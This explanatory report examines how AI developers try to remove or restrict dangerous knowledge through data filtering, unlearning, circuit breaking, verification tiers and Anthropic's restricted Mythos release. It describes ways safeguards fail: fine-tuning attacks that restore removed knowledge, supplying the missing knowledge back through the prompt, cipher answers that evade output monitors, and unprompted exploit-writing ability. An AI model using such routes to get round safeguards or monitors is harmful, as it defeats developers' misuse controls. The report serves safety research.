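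### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning each model on the scientific papers that had supplied the keywords, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Every model improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. The model with circuit breaking returned to near the unfiltered model's score after a small amount of the same training. Earlier safeguards of this kind had failed in several hundred steps or fewer.

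Deeb and Roger withheld the answers during retraining, so any knowledge that came back must have been hidden in the model. The retraining papers in *Deep Ignorance* cover the subject of the test, so they teach the model new material as well as reveal what was hidden. The experiment therefore measures how much retraining an attacker would need, and a model that still lags after training on the relevant literature has passed a demanding test.

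A milder experiment distinguishes more clearly between hidden and absent knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-breaking model quickly recovered its knowledge, so the knowledge must have been there already. The filtered models' scores didn't change. A company that customises an open-weight model for its own business could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but would be unlikely to undo filtering.

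O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biology to the final stage of training, hoping to make the missing facts harder to learn. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores. The filtered models could also still use the missing information when the prompt contained it. Other groups had disappointing results when they filtered out toxic language, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. Rudeness doesn't depend on particular facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents.

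### Filtering out single tokens

Filtering out whole documents is often too coarse. One article in the data that Rathi and Radford used praises a water-saving way of growing vegetables and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. Removing the article would discard the gardening information, but keeping it would leave some medical information in the training data. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens and kept the rest of the text.

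To do this, Rathi and Radford needed labels showing which tokens were medical, and none existed. They used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 model into thousands of separate features, and picked out about 600 that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so that it covered a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only its last word. This took too much computation to run on an entire training set, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads the text in both directions, since only the context shows whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computing.

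They then tried two ways of using the labels in training. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but it doesn't learn to predict them. In removal, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token. Removal makes the text choppier, but it worked better.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. Filtering tokens also caused a much larger "compute slowdown", which is how many times more computing the filtered model used in training than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times for token filtering and about 30 times for document filtering. Both figures rose as the models grew.

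The 7,000 figure doesn't measure the effort an attack would take, because an attacker who has the filtered model starts with one that can already handle English and some biology, and only has to add the missing subject. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the model with token removal took 13 times as much text to match the unfiltered model as one treated with RMU did. The model with document filtering took 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. Those margins are useful but far smaller than 7,000.

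The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on questions from two medical entrance and licensing exams. Their answers to ordinary health questions were often nonsense. For example, one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. False medical advice stated confidently is itself a hazard, so a developer would want such a model to decline health questions.

Some researchers had doubted that a model could learn to refuse questions about a dangerous subject filtered from its training, because they thought it had to understand the subject to recognise it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions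 almost as often as health questions.

Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material, which is easier than judging whether something is harmful. The drawback is that the model has trouble telling unfamiliar subjects from each other. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removed several subjects could probably not teach the model a different response to each. This hardly matters for preventing misuse, since the model can give the same refusal for all of them. Filtering and refusal training can therefore work together, with the model refusing questions about the subjects it doesn't know.

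However, when Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text, but then the model loses more of the knowledge it should keep.

### Anthropic's test on weapons knowledge

Medicine and WMDP's biology are stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered the dangerous knowledge itself, removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. But they still measured the result with WMDP questions.

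Their results were more modest. At the setting they chose, filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. This removed a third of the model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. Scores for prose, code, natural science and general knowledge did not drop significantly. The results for mathematics were noisier. Some filter settings hurt performance and others improved it.

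Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples of dangerous documents, so they used a language model to write some and compared classifiers on those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model given written instructions on what to flag, did best. It was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used a small fine-tuned classifier to find suspect documents and the large model to check them. Unexpectedly, the model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked best. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented ones, in which case a classifier's score on a test set is a poor guide to how well it will filter.

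Filtering removed only a third of the knowledge here, while in *Deep Ignorance* it brought the model close to chance. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues started from a model that knew little of the subject, which left less knowledge to remove and made differences harder to detect. They may also have removed less text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of unsolved research questions, points out that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, so such comparisons are mostly guesswork. Chen and colleagues left retraining to future work, so their study doesn't show how long even this reduction would last.

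### Training against a subject from the start

Filtering leaves gaps in a model's knowledge but doesn't stop the model from filling them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a form of unlearning to pre-training. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step in reverse on the most medical part of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting it. The same reverse training works poorly on a finished model.

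They then measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest models, with about a billion parameters, needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering alone, 0.15 million when RMU was added after training, and 0.23 million after token filtering. With suppression during pre-training, they needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with document filtering. In the smallest models, suppression had only a threefold advantage over document filtering. At the largest size, suppression also did less harm to the models' knowledge of biology than token filtering did.

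Still, these are small amounts of text. At about three quarters of a word per token, 0.10 million tokens is roughly one novel and 2.09 million is about 20 novels. Even the larger amount is only 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. Glarou and Jaggi say that every method they tried failed within the budget they allowed.

This seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models still lagged after 305 million tokens, probably partly because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical paper. Much of that ability depends on vocabulary and phrasing, which recur on every page and which a model relearns quickly. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts, each of which may appear in only a few papers. An attacker wants facts and working procedures, so question answering is the more relevant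 measure of danger. A claim such as "resists 300 million tokens" therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

### From small models to real threats

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Within the range tested, filtering seems to work better on larger models. The slowdown that Rathi and Radford found grew with every increase in model size, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process protein sequences instead of words. After viral proteins were removed from their training data, models with up to 3 billion parameters became worse at viral proteins and no worse at others, and the lost ability was harder to restore in larger models. This matters because developers of open-weight biology models such as Evo 2 already rely on filtering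 to prevent misuse, according to Wei, Siegel and Henderson in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

The trend could reverse. Rathi and Radford point out that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip past a filter. Models much stronger than the ones they were training also supplied the labels for their classifiers, and developers of the most advanced models won't have that help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites an early result from a bigger model, a 2025 study in which a version of filtering proved ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The review also lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

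Using medicine as the proxy probably makes filtering look easier than it would be for dangerous knowledge. Medicine is a large field with its own vocabulary, so a classifier can find it. Knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon overlaps heavily with ordinary microbiology, so it would be harder to remove without harming legitimate research. Rathi and Radford add that their classifier looks for text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model good at it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP tests factual knowledge, so a model's score is weak evidence of its ability to interpret images or use software tools, which real assistance might involve.

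Filtering also hurts some users more than the benchmarks suggest. A slight drop in a model's score on a biology exam may matter a great deal to a virologist, even if it matters little to most people. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with the same abilities for everyone. The company has been looking for ways to confine sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the weights.

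The longest retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues don't regard that as much of an obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They also note that a cleverer attack might succeed sooner. They think good data is harder to get than computing time. Building the WMDP tests and collections of papers cost more than $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering protects most against people who know little biology, and least against a state laboratory whose scientists could write the missing text.

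## What can a model still do without the missing knowledge?

A language model that lacks a fact can look it up or work it out, and some skills hardly depend on particular facts. Filtering and unlearning act on stored knowledge, which is what a model can produce from its weights alone, and most of the tests described so far measured only that. Capability is broader, because a reasonable effort to draw it out can include giving the model documents, connecting it to a search engine and letting it reason at length before it answers.

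### Looking the information up

Language models can use information in a prompt even if it wasn't in their training data, an ability called in-context learning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues measured how far this ability defeats filtering. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the collection they had used to build their keyword list and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

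The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered model. But filtered models that also had circuit breaking mostly failed to give the right answer, even when the abstract in the prompt contained it. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity based on the text's topic, so it affects information in the prompt as well as knowledge stored in the weights.

But a little fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, and a passage in the prompt can then supply the knowledge that filtering removed. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the open-book test, all of their defences failed.

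They also defend filtering by arguing that an attacker who can give the model a search tool can use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This argument is fair for the test they ran, since they had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer from the abstract. It is weaker when the reading is the hard part. A model might find forty papers, notice where they contradict each other and turn the result into steps a beginner could follow. The beginner could not have done that alone, and the model might need little stored knowledge of the subject to do it. The open-book test does not rule this out, because each question came with one short passage that contained the answer.

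A year earlier, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had argued that better deletion can't solve the problem. They use the word "ununlearning" for putting removed knowledge back through the prompt. Let M be the original model, M′ the model after unlearning, x a question on the removed subject and c the text that the user adds. Ununlearning has succeeded when

M′(c + x) ≈ M(x)

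The best possible unlearning would leave a model as if it had never seen the material. That model could still learn the material from its prompt, and so could a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a toy world of animals. A cat is anything with the right ears, eyes and tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can restore it by asking about big striped cats, because every part of the definition is still in the model. Deleting "striped" would prevent this, but the model could then no longer reason about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues see the same conflict when a developer wants a model that can help with school chemistry but knows nothing about making bombs.

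This route requires someone to supply the definition. The user in the example can do this because they already know what a tiger is. An attacker who doesn't know which technique is missing can't describe it to the model, although a model with a search tool may find a description without the attacker's help.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who removes knowledge must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect those filters to be imperfect, and a malicious user can learn even from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. Filtering also requires the developer to control the service, so it doesn't help with open-weight models.

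### Working it out

A developer can delete every statement of a fact from the training data and still leave evidence for it. For example, several standard laboratory protocols might together imply something that none of them states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can combine such evidence during training.

The researchers gave Paris and four other large cities meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place. These places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby place wouldn't reveal the answer. The researchers also added small errors to the distances to keep the model from matching them to figures it had memorised.

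The researchers then asked which country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there. No training document had answered these questions, and the model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. It still did consistently better than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. In other experiments, models trained on the results of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could often define the function that connected them.

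GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. But the ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex patterns.

Identifying Paris is easier than rediscovering a removed fact. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris in training and only had to connect a new name to it. It also had thousands of statements to work from, whereas the traces a filter misses are likely to be few and mixed. But both models are old and weak by current standards, and the researchers didn't let them reason step by step, as newer models routinely do.

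Later studies have extended the result. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) is about models that use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they are given later. It also cites work by Betley and others in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour.

Some contributors to AI safety forums argue that a system able to reason and learn will quickly rediscover any concept its makers left out, and that its makers won't remove those abilities because the system would be much less useful without them. This is persuasive for knowledge that follows from theory, since a good physicist can recalculate a number missing from a textbook. It is less persuasive for knowledge that comes only from experiment, because nobody can deduce exactly how a particular virus behaved in a particular animal. A model would have to find the record or get someone to repeat the experiment.

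A developer who caught a model reconstructing a removed subject could try to trace the training documents it relied on and remove those too, but each attempt might require another expensive training run. On a hosted service, a cheaper defence is to have a second model read the first one's reasoning and stop it when it approaches a forbidden subject, but this works only if the reasoning is written down. The inferences in *Connecting the Dots* seem to have happened during training, so there would have been no written reasoning for a second model to read.

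### Why filtering can improve with scale and still fail

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but they measured effectiveness by the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. Both kinds became better at predicting medical text with more computing, and the gap widened because the filtered ones improved more slowly. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the forum argument.

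A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that the error in predicting medical text is proportional to C^(−a) without filtering and to C^(−b) with it, where C is the computing used in training and b is smaller than a. The compute slowdown, meaning the ratio of computing needed with and without filtering, then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − b/a)

With the invented values a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a hundredfold increase in computing makes the slowdown ten times larger, but the filtered model's error still falls by about a fifth.

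Rathi and Radford tested what the models had learned, not whether they could work out a missing treatment by reasoning from the biology they had kept. Even their largest model was probably too small to do that. Larger filtered models could therefore fall further behind unfiltered ones in recall while becoming better at working things out. To find out, a developer would have to filter the training data of a leading model, give the model plenty of time to reason, and check how much of the removed subject it could reconstruct.

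### Cyber skill without cyber training

A model can recover missing facts by looking them up or working them out. But some dangerous capabilities depend much less on facts that a filter could remove. The clearest case is cyber offence, finding flaws in software and exploiting them to break in.

The forum post *On excluding dangerous information from training* proposed removing cybersecurity material from training data along with dangerous biology. This would include descriptions of known flaws, methods of exploiting them and attackers' tools, which the author considered "fairly narrow and self-contained". One reader objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code. The author replied that ordinary developers need to know common mistakes to write safe code but have no use for attack techniques. Another reader worried about an AI clever enough to learn hacking from scratch.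 The post had acknowledged this possibility, but its author thought that models able to invent the techniques, or fetch them from the internet, were still some way off.

In 2026 models began to show such skill without special training. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic gave it ordinary tools for analysing programs, with no specific instructions or specialised knowledge. It found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Because the flaws were unknown, the training data could not have described them.

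Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" in cyber ability, which was the main reason the company restricted its release. Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter. Coding skill carries over to security because a programmer has to find a flaw and understand how the program goes wrong before fixing it, and an attacker starts in the same way.

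Anthropic's researchers worried most about the next stage. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

Anthropic then experimented with selectively reducing cyber ability while training Claude Opus 4.7, which was released the same month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the results in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the finished model was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 and far behind Mythos Preview, although its general ability had improved. This may have been a modest success, since cyber skill would normally have risen with general ability, but it is hard to be sure without a second Opus 4.7 trained in the usual way. Even if the experiment worked, it left Opus 4.7 about level with a model that had already found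 500 unknown flaws.

The effect didn't last in later models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the company avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general. The table gives results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, all with the safeguards switched off. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview.

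| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox flaws | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Full exploits of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, over repeated attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

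Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but turned fewer of them into working attacks. This gives the forum post some support. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, but exploiting one takes techniques that most programmers never need, so the ability to exploit flaws may be easier to withhold from a model. The two models probably differ in other ways, so the choice of training tasks may explain only part of the gap.

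The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less encouraging, because Opus 5 produced six times as many working Firefox exploits even though Anthropic avoided cyber tasks in training both models. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits in the Chrome test, and Anthropic attributes whatever cyber skill Sonnet 5 has to general ability.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found little difference between Opus 5 and the Mythos models on simulated attacks, and judged them similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks from the inside. On one simulated network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. In September, Anthropic reported that the newer Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Avoiding cyber tasks may therefore keep a model behind the strongest attackers of its time,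 but it doesn't hold the model's skill at a fixed, safe level.

Avoiding these tasks is a milder measure than data filtering, because a model can still learn about security from its pre-training text. Filtering out that text as well would probably weaken the model's ability to exploit flaws more than its ability to find them. But a model that can read code closely, run it and study each crash produces its own information about where a program is weak, and a filter can't remove that information because it doesn't exist until the model runs the program.

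### Where removal is plausible

The more that dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary knowledge, the harder it is for a developer to remove it cleanly. This overlap is called entanglement. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that many concepts have both good and bad uses. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same concept, even filtering single tokens can't separate the two uses.

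Developers therefore have to leave some dangerous material in or take some useful material out. Shilov and colleagues note that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of the hazardous documents only at a setting where fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Leaving more in is also risky. When they tried to keep Spanish out of a small bilingual model, filtering became much less effective once even a few Spanish stories got through.

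They also tested whether removing neighbouring subjects makes biology harder to relearn. They trained two small models on English Wikipedia, one without the biology articles and the other also without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained both on biology. The first model needed 85 million tokens to match an unfiltered model, and the second needed 92 million. Removing three more fields therefore increased the training needed to relearn biology by only about 8%, which is a small benefit for the loss of so much useful knowledge.

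Removal is most plausible for precise facts and procedures that appear in few documents, were discovered through experiments and matter little to other work. Parts of virology and weapons chemistry fit this description. Even there, removal covers only some of the danger. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic distinguishes the threat of a model that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons from the threat of a model that replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

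A filter can target the documented methods that known weapons depend on heavily, but developing new weapons depends more on research skill, which a model could acquire from harmless science. Anthropic expects the most substantial biological risks from AI to arise in long, autonomous research tasks. If that is right, filtering protects least against the biological threat that Anthropic considers most serious.

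Removing knowledge of cyber offence isn't plausible in any model meant to program well. One reader of *On excluding dangerous information from training* suggested training a model on no code at all. That would probably prevent most dangerous programming, but few programmers would want to use the model. A developer that sells coding assistants has to leave the skill in the model and control how people use it.

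## How do developers restrict who can use a dangerous capability?

A developer that has to leave a dangerous capability in its model can still decide who uses that capability and on what terms. Shevlane calls this structured access. The developer controls how users interact with the model to prevent them from doing harm, and must also prevent them from evading the controls by altering the model or building a copy without them.

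Owners of other risky equipment already work this way. Some laboratories print DNA for customers, who never use the printer themselves. The laboratory has to screen each order because a customer might want the DNA for a biological weapon.

### Information and tools

A model's weights are information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. Run on a suitable computer, they are also a tool that can write an essay or find a flaw in a program. Structured access means letting people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

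Earlier debates about responsible release were mostly about which information to withhold. Shevlane illustrates the weakness of that approach with DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried that its replies were often offensive. They published the model without the final code needed to generate text. This blocked good and bad uses alike for anyone without the code, and anyone who found a substitute online could use the chatbot without restriction.

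A developer that shares only the tool has more options, which Shevlane divides into two groups. One group, use controls, governs who may use the system, for what purposes and how much. Some of these controls are part of the software, such as refusal training and filters. Others are procedures, such as vetting applicants, capping queries and closing the accounts of people who break the rules.

Developers can also restrict how people modify and copy a model, so that they can't get around the limits on its use. They can keep the weights private and guard the servers against theft. But a user can imitate a model without stealing it, by training a new model on a large number of its answers. A cap on queries slows this down. Customers can still fine-tune the model if the developer vets their proposed changes and runs the training on its own machines.

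Researchers have tried to build similar protection into models that run on the customer's hardware. One technique trains a model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key. Another makes the model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it. Shevlane considers this approach difficult, but some products must run the model locally. A self-driving car, for example, can't depend on a constant internet connection.

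A developer that hosts its model can withdraw a dangerous feature later, so it doesn't have to foresee every effect at release, including those that depend on tools that don't exist yet. But withdrawal only prevents future use. A customer who has already used the model to write a working attack on a bank's software still has the attack after the developer closes their account.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

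OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, in which the smaller versions came out first, was an early attempt to limit misuse. Shevlane doesn't count it as structured access, because once people downloaded a version, OpenAI couldn't see or control how they modified or used it.

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself and let approved users send requests through an API. It classed extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, forbade sending spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case.

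OpenAI let outside companies build products on GPT-3 if the products had a narrow purpose. It didn't want anyone to build an open-ended chatbot, but one that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. A company could build such a chatbot by attaching to every question a few sample exchanges in which the chatbot answers mathematics questions and declines one about politics. Since every prompt passed through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could in principle notice if the company later loosened this format. Shevlane adds that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial. Controls that prevent misuse also protect a product from imitators, so a company's decision to restrict a model is not in itself evidence that the model is dangerous.

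### Checking who is asking

OpenAI could review a mathematics chatbot before it went on sale, but nobody can review every question people ask a general assistant. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes a system for deciding whether to answer each question, based partly on the user's identity.

Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. A filter that reads only the text must treat both people alike. Refusing denies the researcher the answer, while answering lets the attacker collect several harmless-looking answers and assemble them, as the car thief did with the ignition questions. Users can explain why they are asking, but anyone can falsely claim to work at a hospital.

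Under the proposal, the developer first works with experts to sort sensitive content into risk categories. Biologists already grade dangerous organisms by the precautions a laboratory must take. The experts would have to go further and divide the handling of such an organism into tasks, such as obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running the special equipment. They would then judge how often people use knowledge of each task to cause harm. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a sign that this is possible, because its schedules cover both controlled compounds and their ingredients. But some harmful projects may consist entirely of tasks that honest scientists also need to do.

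The developer next decides what proof users must provide to access each category. In Wybitul's illustration, basic biology stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR require an identity check, and information on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. Commercial services already verify identity for less than $2 per user. An identity check creates a record that investigators can use, which may deter some people, but it doesn't show whether a user's purpose is good or bad.

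A developer could train a separate model for each level of clearance, so that the models most people use lack the forbidden knowledge, but the developer might then have to maintain dozens of models. A cheaper method is to have a classifier read each answer as the model produces it. The classifier has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it monitors, and an attacker may get the model to answer in a cipher that the classifier can't read.

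If the answer falls into a restricted category, the system checks the user's credentials. Users with the required credentials get the answer, while others are refused and told which verification they need. When the classification is uncertain, the system can answer but keep a more detailed log, or hold the answer for further safety review. It can also tighten restrictions for users who repeatedly trigger them.

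### The cost to honest users

A developer could use this verification system only for questions its model would otherwise refuse. Honest users would lose nothing, because they could still accept the refusal or get verified. Safety need not decline either, if verification is strict enough to stop nearly all attackers.

Stopping people from assembling harmless-looking answers is more burdensome, because the developer has to demand verification for answers it now gives freely. Wybitul estimated this burden for pathogen biology under a deliberately crude rule that every query on the subject requires verification. Anthropic had published the topics of a million conversations with Claude, and Wybitul found that those with descriptions containing fragments such as "virus", "microb" or "immune" made up 0.85% of the total. For comparison, Wybitul cites an Anthropic filter that wrongly refuses about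 0.5% of queries.

The figure is rough because the list of fragments included "neuro", which catches brain research, and the data left out business customers who reach the model through the API. The check would also affect some users much more than others. A similar count for all of biology gave 2.98%, so more than a quarter of biology conversations would trigger the check. Most people would never notice it, but a microbiologist who refused to get verified might find the assistant nearly useless.

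Wybitul acknowledges two other drawbacks. The system links real names to questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. It could also exclude competent researchers in countries that don't issue the certificates it would rely on, unless the developer approves them by hand.

A more basic weakness is that credentials are only indirect evidence of intentions. A certified scientist who wants to do harm would pass the check, and so would someone using that scientist's account. Wybitul proposes a design but doesn't test it, and says that nobody had validated any of the classification methods for this purpose. Within a year, AI companies were running similar systems for cybersecurity.

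### Why let defenders go first?

The companies' programmes rest on an argument for differential access, which means giving defenders better access to a capability than attackers have. If a developer withholds a strong model from everyone, defenders can't use it, but attackers may still get a similar one from a less careful developer. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Giving defenders the model months early lets them fix flaws that attackers would have found.

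Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, calls this period an "adaptation window". How long it lasts depends on competitors. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would match its restricted model within 6 to 12 months and might release their versions without safeguards.

The argument assumes that defenders can make use of a head start. After finding a flaw, someone must confirm it, write a fix and persuade users to install it, so a head start is more promising for web browsers, which update themselves, than for the control systems of a power station. It is less promising still for biology, where the equivalent of a software fix might be a new vaccine that has to be developed, tested and manufactured.

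### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In *Project Glasswing* (April 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and had no plans for a general release. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got access, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose them for the importance of their code. It had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

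In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, all of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. The recipients included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

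There is good evidence that the model helped these defenders find flaws. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them within a month. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free for anyone to use and often depends on volunteers. The table gives the results up to May.

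| Open-source flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the projects | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws now fixed | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports were unchecked because certain projects asked for the findings immediately. Only 14% of the reported flaws had been fixed, partly because many reports were recent. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

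Meanwhile, companies using the weaker, publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these flaws were, so the totals aren't directly comparable. It says the companies were faster largely because they were repairing their own code. If so, what a head start can achieve depends more on how many people can make repairs than on how strong the model is. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had uncovered many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

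It is harder to tell whether the restriction kept attackers out. Anthropic's updates report how many flaws defenders found, but there is no count of attacks the restriction prevented. Even if there were no known attacks using Mythos, that would be weak evidence, because victims seldom learn which tools an attacker used.

### Widening the gate

About 200 organisations had access by June, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A calculation with invented numbers shows why it is hard to expand that far. Suppose that each organisation gives 20 people access, and that each year one person in 10,000 misuses it or loses an account to a thief. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is

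1 − (1 − 0.0001)^4,000 ≈ 33%

With 200,000 organisations, vetting would fail about 400 times a year. Developers can hope that vetting never fails in a small programme, but in a large one they have to detect failures quickly and limit the damage.

Anthropic's newer programme has measures for both. It began this spring to let security professionals use the company's public models with fewer blocks. In one security researcher's account, published in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), Claude's safeguards blocked the work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon. Wybitul predicted this benefit for honest users whom a filter would otherwise refuse. A check that takes a few hours may also be easier for an impostor to pass, although one applicant's experience is weak evidence of how thorough the checks were.

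Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes the expanded program that opened in October. The program's three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, all include Mythos 5.1. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. Individuals with a paid subscription can apply for the lowest tier, so within six months access to a Mythos model had widened from about 50 organisations to any independent researcher who could pass the checks.

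Anthropic works with the US government to review applicants for the highest tier. In June, the government had ordered the company to suspend all access to two of its models. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

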